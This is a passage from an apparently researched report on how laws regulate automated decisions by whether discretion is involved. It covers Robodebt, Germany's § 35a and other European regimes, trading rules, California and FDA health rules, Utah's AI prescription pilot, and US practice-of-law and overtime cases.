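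Officials had plenty of warning. In late 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. By the end of May 2017 a tribunal had rejected it as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman nevertheless concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The government conceded a test case in November 2019, then cancelled the debts and promised refunds.

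In July 2023, a Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that averaging broke the income rules in the Social Security Act and often gave inaccurate results, and that the demands caused suffering to recipients and their dependants. Some people went without food, and some took their own lives.

A 2021 settlement had already provided A$112 million. After the Royal Commission made thousands of documents public, the victims' lawyers added a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is compensation. Most people who repaid an invalid debt can take A$1,750 without further evidence or seek an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Close relatives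 and partners can claim for psychiatric illness if a debt contributed materially to the recipient's death. The court expects the last payments by the end of July 2028.

About 125,000 people had registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which apparently includes the cancelled debts.

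### Which test would have caught it?

A noise audit would have found nothing wrong with Robodebt, because the same income figures always produced the same debt. The expected-loss calculation is a much better guide to whether the debts needed review. The claims averaged about A$4,100 per person, so if a review had cost A$60, checking every debt would have been worthwhile once more than about 1.5 percent of them were wrong, even without counting the distress caused by wrong debts.

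But someone would have had to find out how many debts were wrong. The system treated silence as confirmation, so an error rate taken from its own records could have counted every unanswered letter as a success. The department could have taken 500 old files, obtained the payslips, and had officers work out each fortnight's income by hand. Coglianese and Lai recommend this comparison with existing practice. The department would also have had to count losses to recipients, because a false debt that somebody paid would look like a saving in the budget. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

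The two discretion tests give different results. A system-based test would have exempted Robodebt from oversight, just as it would the fee calculator, because dividing by 26 leaves no room for discretion and the software made no judgment about anyone.

A task-based test could have caught the problem, because the law required a finding about what each person had earned in each fortnight. Officers reviewing files before 2015 could ask whether a payslip explained the gap or whether someone had worked for only part of the year. The new system skipped these checks unless the recipient did them. Anyone comparing the statute with the software could have seen this before the first letter went out, without error data.

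Whether the discretion test would have caught Robodebt depends on how the legislature worded the test. If finding facts involves no discretion, as some legal writers hold, the task was rule-bound and the test would have let the machine do it. But the old American definition of a ministerial duty covers only facts already admitted or proved, and in Robodebt the recipient often hadn't admitted the income and the department hadn't proved it.

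The trigger alone would not have been enough, because a clerk could have checked the division and signed each letter without finding out what anyone earned.

A legislature can use more than one trigger. Bavaria, for example, adds quality checks to a discretion rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended duties that would apply wherever government services automate decisions, whether or not they involve discretion. Agencies would tell people in plain language that they use automation, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. The Commission also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and usability. An expert with access to the Robodebt formula could have seen the problem by checking it against one student's payslips.

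## Which governments allow full automation only where no discretion is involved?

Germany, Finland and Hungary have general laws that let public bodies fully automate a decision only if it requires no discretion. These laws differ on what counts as discretion, whether officials can exercise it in advance, and whether the automated system may be a machine-learning model. The German state of Bavaria requires regular checks instead, and the highest constitutional and administrative judges in France and Italy have set other limits.

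### Germany's § 35a

Germany's 1976 Administrative Procedure Act has always had rules for decisions that officials make with the help of machines. Decisions that machines make alone were more controversial. Some lawyers argued that an administrative act (a binding official decision in a particular case) has to express a human will. Ludwigs and Velling (2023), in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, are convinced by the reply that officials express their will when they decide to hand a procedure over to the machine.

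The German parliament, the Bundestag, ended the argument with § 35a, which took effect on 1 January 2017. It is a single sentence, as Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an online copy of the act, shows. Automatic equipment may issue an administrative act entirely by itself if

1. a legal provision permits it, and
2. the decision involves neither *Ermessen* nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum*.

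An authority has *Ermessen* when the law lets it choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. It has a *Beurteilungsspielraum*, or margin of appreciation, when it must judge whether a condition is met and the courts will not fully review that judgment. The inspector in Covilla's example might have a *Beurteilungsspielraum* in judging whether fruit is "rotten" and *Ermessen* in choosing between closing the shop and fining the owner.

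The Bundestag's finance committee, which proposed § 35a, explained that exercising discretion and assessing an individual set of facts both require a human act of will. This fits the reply to the critics. An official who approves a program has approved every result in advance if the law fixes the results, but if the law requires a judgment about one person, nobody can make it before that person's case arrives.

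Ludwigs and Velling find other purposes in the section. It confirms that fully automated acts are valid administrative acts, and it stops agencies from choosing which procedures to automate. It also protects the legislature's freedom to change the law. Programmers have to build every amendment into the software for an automated procedure, which may take a long time, so the section lets the legislature decide where to accept that delay.

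§ 35a doesn't apply when software only prepares a decision for an official. In *Germany*, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) say German law does not strongly restrict such assistance. Their example is the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees, which has used language samples since 2017 to work out where refugees come from. They also warn that officials may stop exercising their discretion and simply accept the algorithm's recommendations.

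Full automation under § 35a has remained rare. The two main examples are online vehicle registration and the household fee for public broadcasting. Regulators began automating vehicle registration in stages in 2015, and automation now covers all standard registrations by private individuals. Broadcasters have been allowed to issue fee notices automatically since 1 June 2020. The provision that allows this, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeats the condition that the decision involve no discretion and no margin of appreciation. Laws on electronic waste, batteries and federal travel expenses also have provisions on automated decisions.

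Traffic lights are a much older example, since German law treats their signals as administrative orders. Read literally, § 35a would have required a new legal provision for the lights to keep operating. Many scholars avoid this by reading an exception into the section, because traffic lights pose none of the dangers the Bundestag had in mind.

### Vague terms, guidelines and only one lawful answer

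German lawyers distinguish discretion from vagueness, which makes § 35a narrower than it looks. Suppose a statute says the benefits office *must* write off any debt that would cause "serious hardship", and the courts fully review how the office interprets those words. The office has no *Ermessen*, because it must write off the debt if the condition is met. It also has no *Beurteilungsspielraum*, because a court can replace the office's interpretation with its own. German law would call this a bound decision, even though two careful officers might disagree about whether repayment would cause the carer who owes 1,800 euros serious hardship. So on its wording, § 35a would not prevent a legislature from letting a machine decide the hardship letters.

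Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give "prevailing public interest" as an example of such a term. It leads to a bound decision, but applying it requires weighing interests in a way that they say algorithms cannot. Some scholars would therefore extend the exclusion to vague terms that are hard to apply. They argue that the Bundestag excluded margins of appreciation because the terms involved are complex, not because courts review them less closely, and that other vague terms can be just as complex. Ludwigs and Velling reply that neither the wording nor the drafting history supports this reading.

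Ludwigs and Velling also think the dispute matters less in practice, because the Bundestag added a duty to § 24 at the same time. An authority that uses automatic equipment must consider any facts the person reports that matter to the individual case and that the automated procedure would miss. For example, if someone writes that they are caring for a sick father and the software can't take this into account, the letter should go to an official. A bill in the Landtag Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, copied both this duty and § 35a into state law.

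That safeguard works well with software that takes fixed inputs, but it may do little with a language model. If the model reads the whole letter, the office can argue that the automated procedure has missed nothing. The father's illness would then no longer be a reason to send the case to an official, and only the disputed wider reading of § 35a would prevent full automation.

An office can limit its own discretion by adopting a guideline. Suppose an office "may" by law let people repay in instalments, and it adopts a guideline that grants instalments to everyone who owes less than 500 euros. Software could easily apply this guideline, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call this a borderline case of permissible automation. The argument from authority is much weaker here because the office has exercised its discretion once, for the whole group, but nobody has considered whether a particular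 claimant should be an exception.

Ludwigs and Velling point out, however, that an internal guideline cannot authorise full automation under § 35a, because the permission must come from a statute, regulation or by-law. They also agree with scholars who would rule out full automation under laws that prescribe a normal result but allow exceptions, because someone has to check whether the case is unusual.

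When the law gives an authority discretion but only one decision would be lawful, German lawyers say the discretion is "reduced to zero". Scholars disagree about whether § 35a permits automation in such cases. Ludwigs and Velling say it does, because the authority in substance has no choice, but only if the reduction comes from guidelines or other reasons that apply generally.

If one person's circumstances remove the office's discretion, someone has to weigh those circumstances before knowing that no alternative is left. For example, the office might get a letter from a dying claimant whose debt it could not lawfully collect. In 2023 Ludwigs and Velling thought it technically impossible, for the time being, for an algorithm to recognise such a case. Language models have made that claim much less convincing, but several scholars also had legal objections, which don't depend on what the technology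 can do because finding that no choice is left is itself an assessment of an individual case.

### What happens if an agency breaks the rule

If an agency automates a bound decision without the necessary legal provision, the decision is usually unlawful but not void. One reason is that the mistake is seldom obvious, because the line between partial and full automation is hard to draw. Since § 35a concerns procedure, the courts may also disregard the breach if it made no difference to the result.

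Scholars disagree about whether an agency can cure the breach afterwards. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer say it can't, because the act's list of curable procedural errors does not include this one. Ludwigs and Velling would apply the list by analogy, and they have some support from the courts. In December 2021 the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia considered a broadcasting-fee notice that might have lacked the necessary permission. It saw no serious reason to doubt that the broadcaster's later decision on the householder's objection had cured any breach. On this approach, people who pay without objecting get no remedy.

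German law is stricter if the automated decision required discretion. Because nobody exercised that discretion, the decision is wrong in substance as well as in procedure. Ludwigs and Velling say the agency cannot cure this defect, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer think it could even make the decision void. The German rule resembles the argument from authority, since the decision fails even if an official would have reached the same result.

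But the restriction doesn't bind the legislature. More specific laws take precedence over the Administrative Procedure Act, so a later statute could allow full automation of a discretionary decision, within constitutional limits. Ludwigs and Velling therefore describe the discretion condition as only a warning to lawmakers.

### Tax assessments and Bavaria's checks

Germany has separate procedural codes for tax and social benefits, and the test in both is worded more loosely. § 155(4) of the tax code lets tax offices issue and correct assessments entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. § 31a of the social code has almost the same wording. Neither code requires a separate legal provision for each procedure.

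The two codes still take discretion into account. According to the finance committee's explanation of § 31a, an official must make the decision if there is discretion or a margin of appreciation, and also if a machine cannot apply the legal condition to the facts. Ludwigs and Velling therefore think a very vague term would be a reason to involve an official. As technology improves, a reason for human handling in 2017 may no longer be one today.

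A tax return leaves the automated process in one of three ways:

- the tax office's risk-management software flags it as unusual
- the office selects it for a random check
- the taxpayer uses a special section of the form to ask for an official.

The risk software resembles the benefits office's fraud score. It uses confidential criteria to select which returns an official reads, and nobody has to show that a selected return calls for judgment. In practice, the tax code comes close to sending returns to officials based on expected loss, with random checks that can reveal errors the software didn't predict.

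Bavaria moved further from § 35a in its Digital Act of 2022. Article 5(2) does not limit full automation to decisions without discretion. Instead, authorities must regularly check fully automated systems for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and if they use AI, they must have suitable controls and legal protection. They must also offer advice, information and hearings offline, with easy-to-find contact details. Ludwigs and Velling add that an authority may enforce a fully automated decision immediately only if a statute allows it.

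Bavaria requires checks of every fully automated system but sets no error rate at which a person must take over, so it doesn't quite make output quality the test for oversight. Accuracy is not one of the three criteria for these checks. A check of appropriateness should include it, but a check of cost-effectiveness might have favoured Australia's Robodebt, because false debts looked like savings.

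Leaving aside that German social law has its own rule, the two approaches would treat the benefits office's systems very differently. § 35a would let the fee calculator run alone once a provision permitted it, and does not itself require anyone to check the income bands. Bavaria's checks could find the outdated table. If the law says the office "may" write off debts, § 35a would keep the letter reader from deciding alone. Bavaria's article would not prevent this, and the letter reader would be hard to check for objectivity without an answer key.

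Some evidence suggests that § 35a discourages automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer say that agencies have barely used full automation so far, partly because the legal framework is restrictive. Ludwigs and Velling cite a critic who calls the discretion condition a massive brake on e-government. The tax authorities, which have a looser code, have become the pioneers of automation.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the discretion condition. § 35a also requires a specific legal provision, which could by itself keep the numbers low, and tax offices would probably have automated early under any wording because so much of their work is routine. The amount of automation also doesn't show whether the decisions are good. A fairer comparison would take one procedure that Bavaria and a neighbouring state had both automated, such as residents' parking permits, and count the errors and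 successful objections in each state. Broadcasting fees would be a poor choice because the interstate treaty imposes the discretion condition in Bavaria as well.

The federal legislature has not followed Bavaria. The Bundestag passed a revision of the Administrative Procedure Act on 21 May 2026, according to a federal progress report on modernising the state (Bundesregierung, 2026). The amendments in *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) change the rules on electronic communication and on permits that take effect when an authority misses its deadline, but leave § 35a unchanged.

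### Finland

Finland's law grew out of a dispute about who is responsible for automated decisions. The Finnish constitution makes every civil servant individually liable for official acts. The tax administration had named "process owners" who would be liable for automated decisions, and the immigration service proposed to make the manager of its services liable. According to Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025), in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, the Parliamentary Ombudsman and parliament's Constitutional Law Committee objected and asked for general legislation. The committee called the immigration service's solution formal and artificial.

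Parliament passed a new chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act in 2023, and it took effect on 1 May. It allows an authority to automate a decision only if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official or other case handler has already dealt with the part that does. For example, a caseworker in a benefits office could read a letter and record that repayment would cause serious hardship. Software could then look up the reduction in a table and issue the decision with no further human check.

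The law also allows only systems that follow rules set by people to decide alone, though machine learning may still assist officials. By contrast, § 35a does not mention the type of technology, and Mäntylä and colleagues understand it to allow machine learning as long as the decision involves no discretion. German agencies have so far mostly used systems with fixed rules, according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer.

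Germany's § 35a test depends only on the task, while Finland adds a condition about the system. Under § 35a, a German legislature could let the language model that reads payslips and works out home-care fees decide alone, because the fee table leaves no discretion. Finland would not allow this, even if the model made fewer mistakes than the old calculator. The Finnish exclusion is broader than a test of whether the system exercises discretion, because it covers every learned model, even one that exercises no judgment in the case.

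Several Finnish agencies explain publicly how they apply the law. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, automates decisions that need no case-by-case consideration and passes matters that need further investigation to an official. It does not use learning AI for automated decisions. *Automated decision-making*, a page from the Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus), describes the two situations in which the law permits automation and says that people can ask for a review of an automated decision that goes against them. The tax administration and the social insurance institution also automate many routine decisions.

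PRH, the Finnish Patent and Registration Office, takes its rules either from legislation or from "established decisional practice". The second source resembles the German case of an agency that binds itself by guideline. Officials may once have had to think about a type of application, but after enough similar decisions their practice becomes a rule that a machine can follow. This doesn't mean the practice was a good one, and automating it makes it harder for a later official to depart from it quietly.

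Finland does not leave rule-bound systems unchecked. Before an agency starts using one, it must

- assess whether the automation is lawful
- document the processing rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful
- show how it has made sure that the procedure does not discriminate unlawfully
- test the system and arrange to monitor the quality of its decisions
- record who is responsible for each task
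- publish a decision to deploy the system.

Agencies that already had automated procedures got 18 months to meet these requirements. Each automated decision must include a notice that a machine made it. An official must handle any request for review, with narrow exceptions in areas such as tax. Public-sector employees who are not civil servants face criminal liability similar to that of civil servants when they carry out tasks these rules regulate.

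These duties address part of the case for a quality test. Under the Finnish rules, whether a person must take the decision depends on whether it involves discretion, but the office would have to test and monitor even the fee calculator. The office could still miss the outdated income bands if it tested the software against the same outdated table.

Some Finnish researchers doubt that the law can cleanly separate work that involves discretion from work that doesn't. Mäntylä and colleagues report these researchers' concern that an agency has some latitude in deciding which cases need no individual consideration. Designers also make choices when they select and word the rules, and it isn't always obvious whether a phrase in a statute leaves discretion. An agency that wants to automate is therefore the first to judge whether it may, although its published deployment decision gives others something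 to challenge.

### Hungary and Austria

Automated decision-making is the fastest of Hungary's three procedures for handling applications. One route lets an authority decide an application automatically if a statute or government decree allows it, all the data are available when the application arrives, nobody has an opposing interest, and the decision requires no deliberation. The authority then has 24 hours to decide. If the facts are clear but someone must exercise discretion, an official decides in a summary procedure within eight days. A full procedure can take 60 days. Hungarian authorities mostly use automated decisions for official certificates. An applicant who dislikes the automated result has five days to request the full procedure.

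Hungary's condition about opposing interests would rule out full automation for some decisions that involve no discretion. For example, a clear rule may settle a boundary dispute between two neighbours, but Hungary would still have an official hear them.

Austrian law generally requires a person to approve every written decision. A government bill would change this by adding § 18a to the General Administrative Procedure Act. The bill's explanatory notes (*Erläuterungen*) say that some discretion does not in itself rule out full automation. An authority might settle in advance, by regulation or decree, how it will use its discretion in simple types of cases, and programmers could then build those choices into the software.

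The Austrian version goes further than the Finnish exception for matters that an official has already dealt with. In the Finnish hardship example, the caseworker has read the claimant's letter, whereas Austrian officials would have decided how to treat a type of debtor before the claimant wrote. Germany's lawyers treat deciding in advance like this as a borderline case, but the Austrian notes explicitly allow it.

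The bill would also require every automated decision to be traceable to the authority's will. According to the notes, it can be enough for the head of the authority to approve software with fixed rules, because the rules determine each result in advance. Machine learning would also need training data that others can trace, a documented test phase and continuing checks. The authority would normally have to rule out a system that kept changing how it reached its results.

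Under the bill, anyone who received an automated decision could object, which would cancel it and guarantee a new decision by a person. People could object even if the original decision contained no error, so this answers the demand for a decision on one's own circumstances better than an ordinary appeal. The claimant would still have to act, and the carer with a sick father might not. The bill tries to help by requiring a plain-language summary that also explains how to object.

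### France and Italy

France's Constitutional Council focused more on the system than on the task. In its June 2018 decision 2018-765 DC, it accepted that an authority may base an individual decision on an algorithm alone if the authority has set the rules and criteria beforehand. Those responsible must control the system well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it handled their case. The Council therefore ruled out basing decisions solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the control and validation of those responsible. Mäntylä and colleagues note that one can read the ruling as quite restrictive.

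France's ban on self-revising algorithms is narrower than Finland's exclusion of machine learning. A payslip reader that a supplier trains once and then freezes does not revise itself in use. It might still fail the French requirement that the office explain in detail how it reached a decision, such as why it treated a late wage payment as income for March and not for April. That is easy to explain if the office applied a fixed rule, but with a language model it might have only an explanation generated by the model, which may not match what produced the answer.

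Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion. Its ruling, decision 8472/2019, concerned an algorithm that assigned teachers to posts. The court required that people be able to know an algorithm is involved and understand its logic, that the algorithm not discriminate, and that it not be the only basis for the decision. Someone must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it.

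Italian authorities may therefore use algorithms in more kinds of decision than § 35a allows to be fully automated, but a person must be involved. In the benefits office, the letter reader could recommend writing off the carer's debt as long as a caseworker could overrule it. The same condition would apply to the fee calculator if its fees affected people enough, even though the caseworker would have nothing to judge except whether the calculator had read the table correctly.

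## How do finance, medicine and legal practice regulate by discretion?

Discretion also determines legal duties outside government. Rules on trading venues, health insurance, legal services and overtime pay all depend on whether someone is using judgment, and many of them predate current AI. Few address whether a machine may decide alone, as Germany's rule does. Most determine what one party owes another, so they show what legal consequences a legislature could attach to discretion besides requiring a human decision-maker.

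### Trading venues

MiFID II (*Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2014) distinguishes some trading venues by whether the operator has discretion. A multilateral trading facility (MTF) brings buyers and sellers together under non-discretionary rules. The operator of an organised trading facility (OTF) must execute orders "on a discretionary basis". OTFs handle bonds, derivatives and a few other products, but not shares.

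Suppose an order to buy 500 bonds is waiting when somebody offers 200 at an acceptable price. If these orders match under an MTF's rules, the MTF has to execute the trade. An OTF's operator could hold back, perhaps because it expects a better offer that afternoon.

This freedom comes with duties to clients. Under the European Union's *Specific requirements for OTFs*, the operator must follow the directive's rules on treating clients fairly, checking that services suit them, seeking the best result for their orders and handling those orders properly. Regulators can also demand a detailed description of how the operator will use its discretion. The European Union's *Specific requirements for MTFs* removes nearly all of the client rules between an MTF and its members. A broker that uses an MTF for a client still owes that client these duties, so they fall on whoever makes choices for the client.

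According to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2017), the operator exercises discretion only if it has options and uses judgment to choose among them. Carrying out a client's specific instruction or matching orders at random doesn't count. The operator must also be able to give its reasons, and it must use its discretion in ordinary business rather than just provide for it in the rule book.

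Software can pass this test, because ESMA (2017) states in another answer that AI and algorithms could exercise discretion over placing and withdrawing orders without a person judging each case. It adds that human intervention does not by itself prove that anyone used discretion. Germany's § 35a rests on the opposite view, that discretion requires a human act of will. ESMA's system-based test leads to duties for the operator instead of a requirement that a person decide.

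ESMA's test is less convincing where it expects an OTF's matching algorithm to take account of outside information, such as market conditions elsewhere, to show that it exercises discretion. A program that refuses every match when another venue's price is 0.1 percent better also uses outside information, but it follows a fixed rule that determines every outcome. The algorithm's inputs are therefore at best evidence of discretion.

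### Software that sets the terms of an order

The European Union's MiFID II rules on algorithmic trading apply when a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. They exclude systems that only route orders to a venue, confirm them or process completed trades.

For example, a fund manager might tell a program to buy 10,000 shares before the market closes. If the program only forwards the order to an exchange, it is routing. If it splits the order into twenty lots of 500 and decides when to send each one, it is trading algorithmically.

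Trading still counts as algorithmic when a trader approves each order, according to a non-binding ESMA briefing for national supervisors, announced in ESMA (2026). Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* explains that the algorithm may already have set the order's parameters by the time the trader sees it. Automatically switching venues in response to changing liquidity also counts, because it goes beyond simple routing.

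This trigger applies even to software that exercises no judgment. A script that always sends an order for 500 shares every ten minutes has no latitude, but it still determines quantity and timing. In practice, the test is whether software sets a term of the transaction that a person would otherwise have set. That test would cover both the benefits office's fee calculator and Robodebt.

The resulting duties mostly concern quality. Firms must test their algorithms before using them and after material changes, assess themselves every year, and install controls that automatically block orders beyond set limits. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* adds that systems must withstand twice the message or trade volume of the previous six months. Firms remain solely responsible even for algorithms they bought from someone else.

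### Who may refuse treatment?

California's SB 1120 applies a task-based test to private health insurance. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a doctor's request for treatment for reasons of medical necessity. Software may assist the review, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, but a qualified professional must decide whether the treatment is medically necessary. A program could presumably still flag that a patient's policy had lapsed, but it could not refuse surgery on the ground that physiotherapy would be enough.

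The ban on denials and modifications does not cover approvals, which call for the same clinical judgment. This makes sense if the aim is to protect patients from losing care, but it means the test depends on who could be harmed as well as on discretion.

According to a statement from the California Senate, the law responds to the fear that an algorithm does not fully account for a patient's history and needs and can produce erroneous or biased decisions. The concern about errors would weaken if the software improved, but the law does not exempt accurate software. The law also forbids tools from basing a determination solely on group data, which is close to the objection to judging a claimant by resemblance to other people.

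### Software that advises a doctor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and Congress excluded some software from that category in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, gives the agency's current reading of the exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that software has to meet four conditions:

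1. It does not analyse medical images or certain signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition comes closest to a discretion test because it depends on whether the clinician can still exercise judgment, regardless of how the software works internally. A program that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind the recommendation could qualify, but one that produces a score no doctor can check probably would not.

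In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected clinical decision support software to offer a list of options, because a single recommendation left the clinician less to decide. The agency will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). This applies where only one option is clinically appropriate, much like the German cases in which discretion is "reduced to zero", but somebody still has to judge that there is only one such option. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the change is not a fundamental deregulation, since many existing policies remain.

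### Utah's prescription renewals

The federal exclusion covers only software that advises professionals. Utah has been testing a system from the company Doctronic that is eventually meant to renew most prescriptions without a doctor reviewing them first. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

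Doctronic's system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a treatment or change a dose. Its list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. In the first phase, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of drugs can move to the second phase only after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Doctronic would then send renewals straight to pharmacists and check a 10 percent sample.

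Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing about 72. The reviewing physician agreed with about 66 of those (91 percent) and wanted more information on the other six. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97 percent of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate.

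The 97 percent figure is biased in the system's favor because the second physician saw only the objections. A second review of the 66 approvals might have raised new objections. The sample was also small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents.

The system declined to renew in the other 28 cases, and physicians called 31 percent of those decisions overly cautious. One of the company's founders said it could tune the system to approve more renewals. Deciding how cautious to be is itself a judgment, and a single setting would apply that judgment to every patient.

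The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, calls Doctronic's renewals "routine, guideline-based" and compares them to administrative work. But the office's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) concludes that Doctronic is in effect "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure". The office therefore proposed removing a clause in the company's terms that denied liability for malpractice.

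Both descriptions can be accurate because a renewal involves two questions. The first is whether a valid prescription exists, which the records show. The second is whether the same dose still suits the patient, which may depend on changes in kidney function, blood pressure or mood since the last appointment. By the memorandum's own account, pharmacy records don't reliably capture these changes. The result of a task-based test depends on which question the legislature has in mind.

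The office has tried to reduce the judgment left to the system. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For certain blood thinners, it proposed a fixed set of questions about bleeding, other drugs and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. Such a rule is easier to check than a general instruction to look out for bleeding.

Utah's medical licensing board wanted the pilot suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The first term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office. Even in the second phase, each prescription is issued under a human physician's licence.

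### When does software practise law?

American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, and courts have had to decide how that rule applies to software. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered a website that sold help with bankruptcy forms. Customers entered their debts, income and property, and the software decided where each item belonged on the forms. It also supplied legal citations and selected exemptions, which determine what property a debtor can keep. The site told customers that its program knew the law.

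The court held that the company had engaged in the unauthorised practice of law by going well beyond clerical help and offering what the court called "personalized, albeit automated, counsel". The court relied on several features of the business together, including its claims of expertise, so the case doesn't mean that every form-filling program practises law. The court's working test is whether a service selects legal options for a particular person or only records that person's choices.

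This idea is broader than discretion. The program was an expert system that followed programmed rules, so it may have exercised no discretion of its own. But a debtor would normally want a lawyer's judgment when choosing exemptions, and the court looked at the service the customer received.

In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), David Lola, a lawyer hired through an agency, claimed overtime pay for reviewing documents for a large law firm at 25 dollars an hour. Federal overtime rules exclude licensed lawyers who are practising law. Lola said that his work consisted of looking for specified search terms, sorting documents into set categories and sometimes blacking out text under a protocol.

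A lower court dismissed the claim, but the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit revived it. The court held that practising law under North Carolina law requires "at least a modicum of independent legal judgment", and that the job as Lola described it required none. Because the case was at an early stage, the court had to assume that this description was true. It added that both sides had agreed at the hearing that someone whose tasks a machine could perform entirely is not practising law.

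In 2015, work that a machine could do entirely was usually work that required little judgment, so the comparison with a machine was a reasonable shortcut. It becomes a poor one as machines improve:

1. Suppose that work a machine can do entirely is not the practice of law.
2. Suppose a language model learns to draft a good appeal without help.
3. Then a lawyer who drafts the same appeal by hand is no longer practising law, although the lawyer's work has not changed.

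The conclusion is absurd, because a client would still need the same protection from a bad appeal. The shortcut also conflicts with *Reynoso*, because if nothing a machine can do entirely is legal practice, the bankruptcy website could not have practised law. The rulings do not formally contradict each other, since the courts were applying different states' laws for different purposes, but only the reasoning in *Reynoso* could govern capable software. *Lola*'s other ground, that the protocol left no legal judgment to exercise, still holds because it depends on the worker's instructions, not on what technology can do.

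### Employees with discretion

Employment law has the most detailed definitions of discretion. Under federal overtime regulations, an employer need not pay overtime to certain office staff if they earn enough and their main duty includes "discretion and independent judgment with respect to matters of significance". Exercising this discretion generally means comparing possible courses of action and making a decision. The decision doesn't have to be final, and a manager may still review it. Skill in applying well-established techniques or the standards in a manual is not enough.

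The regulations also separate discretion from stakes. A messenger carrying large sums of cash could cause a heavy loss through carelessness, but has no discretion over a matter of significance. An expected-loss test might well require someone to check the messenger's deliveries.

The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right to join a union, applied a similar idea in *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006). Supervisors lack that right, and a supervisor is someone who uses independent judgment in tasks such as assigning work. The case concerned charge nurses, who assign other nurses to patients. The board held that judgment is not independent if detailed instructions dictate or control it, whether they come from company policy, a superior or a union contract.

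People can still have discretion when a policy governs their work. If a hospital's rules set out every step to take in an emergency but leave the charge nurse to decide whether there is one, the nurse may still exercise independent judgment. A nurse who assigns patients by weighing each patient's condition against each colleague's skills also exercises independent judgment, but one who assigns them only to equalise workloads does not, because that is routine.

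Workers with discretion have less legal protection, so employers have reason to exaggerate how much their workers have. A software company has reason to understate its product's discretion if discretion brings extra duties, as it might under New York City's law on tools that assist or replace discretionary hiring decisions.

### What the tests have in common

Most of these tests start with how much latitude the instructions leave. ESMA disregards choices that a client has dictated, and *Oakwood* disregards choices that a policy controls. This works well for people and ordinary programs because somebody can read the instructions, but it is harder to apply to the benefits office's letter reader. An instruction to recommend a write-off for "serious hardship" leaves a great deal open, and nobody wrote down how the trained model decides what counts.

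Discretion alone is seldom enough for these rules to apply; the decision usually has to be important too. The overtime rules require a matter of significance, California singles out refusals of medical care, and *Reynoso* concerned property that a debtor could lose. If the letter reader could only choose between two polite greetings, it would have discretion, but hardly anyone would want a caseworker to review the choice.

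The laws also hold a person or company responsible for the consequences. A trading firm is responsible for an algorithm it bought, and Utah requires each renewal to be issued under a physician's licence. The laws differ on whether the responsible person must make the decision. ESMA would let the operator's software exercise the discretion while the operator owes the duties, whereas California requires a professional to judge the case. For the letter reader, the first approach would make the office responsible for how the model treats carers, and the second would require a caseworker to judge each letter that the model would otherwise refuse.

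## What counts as discretion in a learned model?

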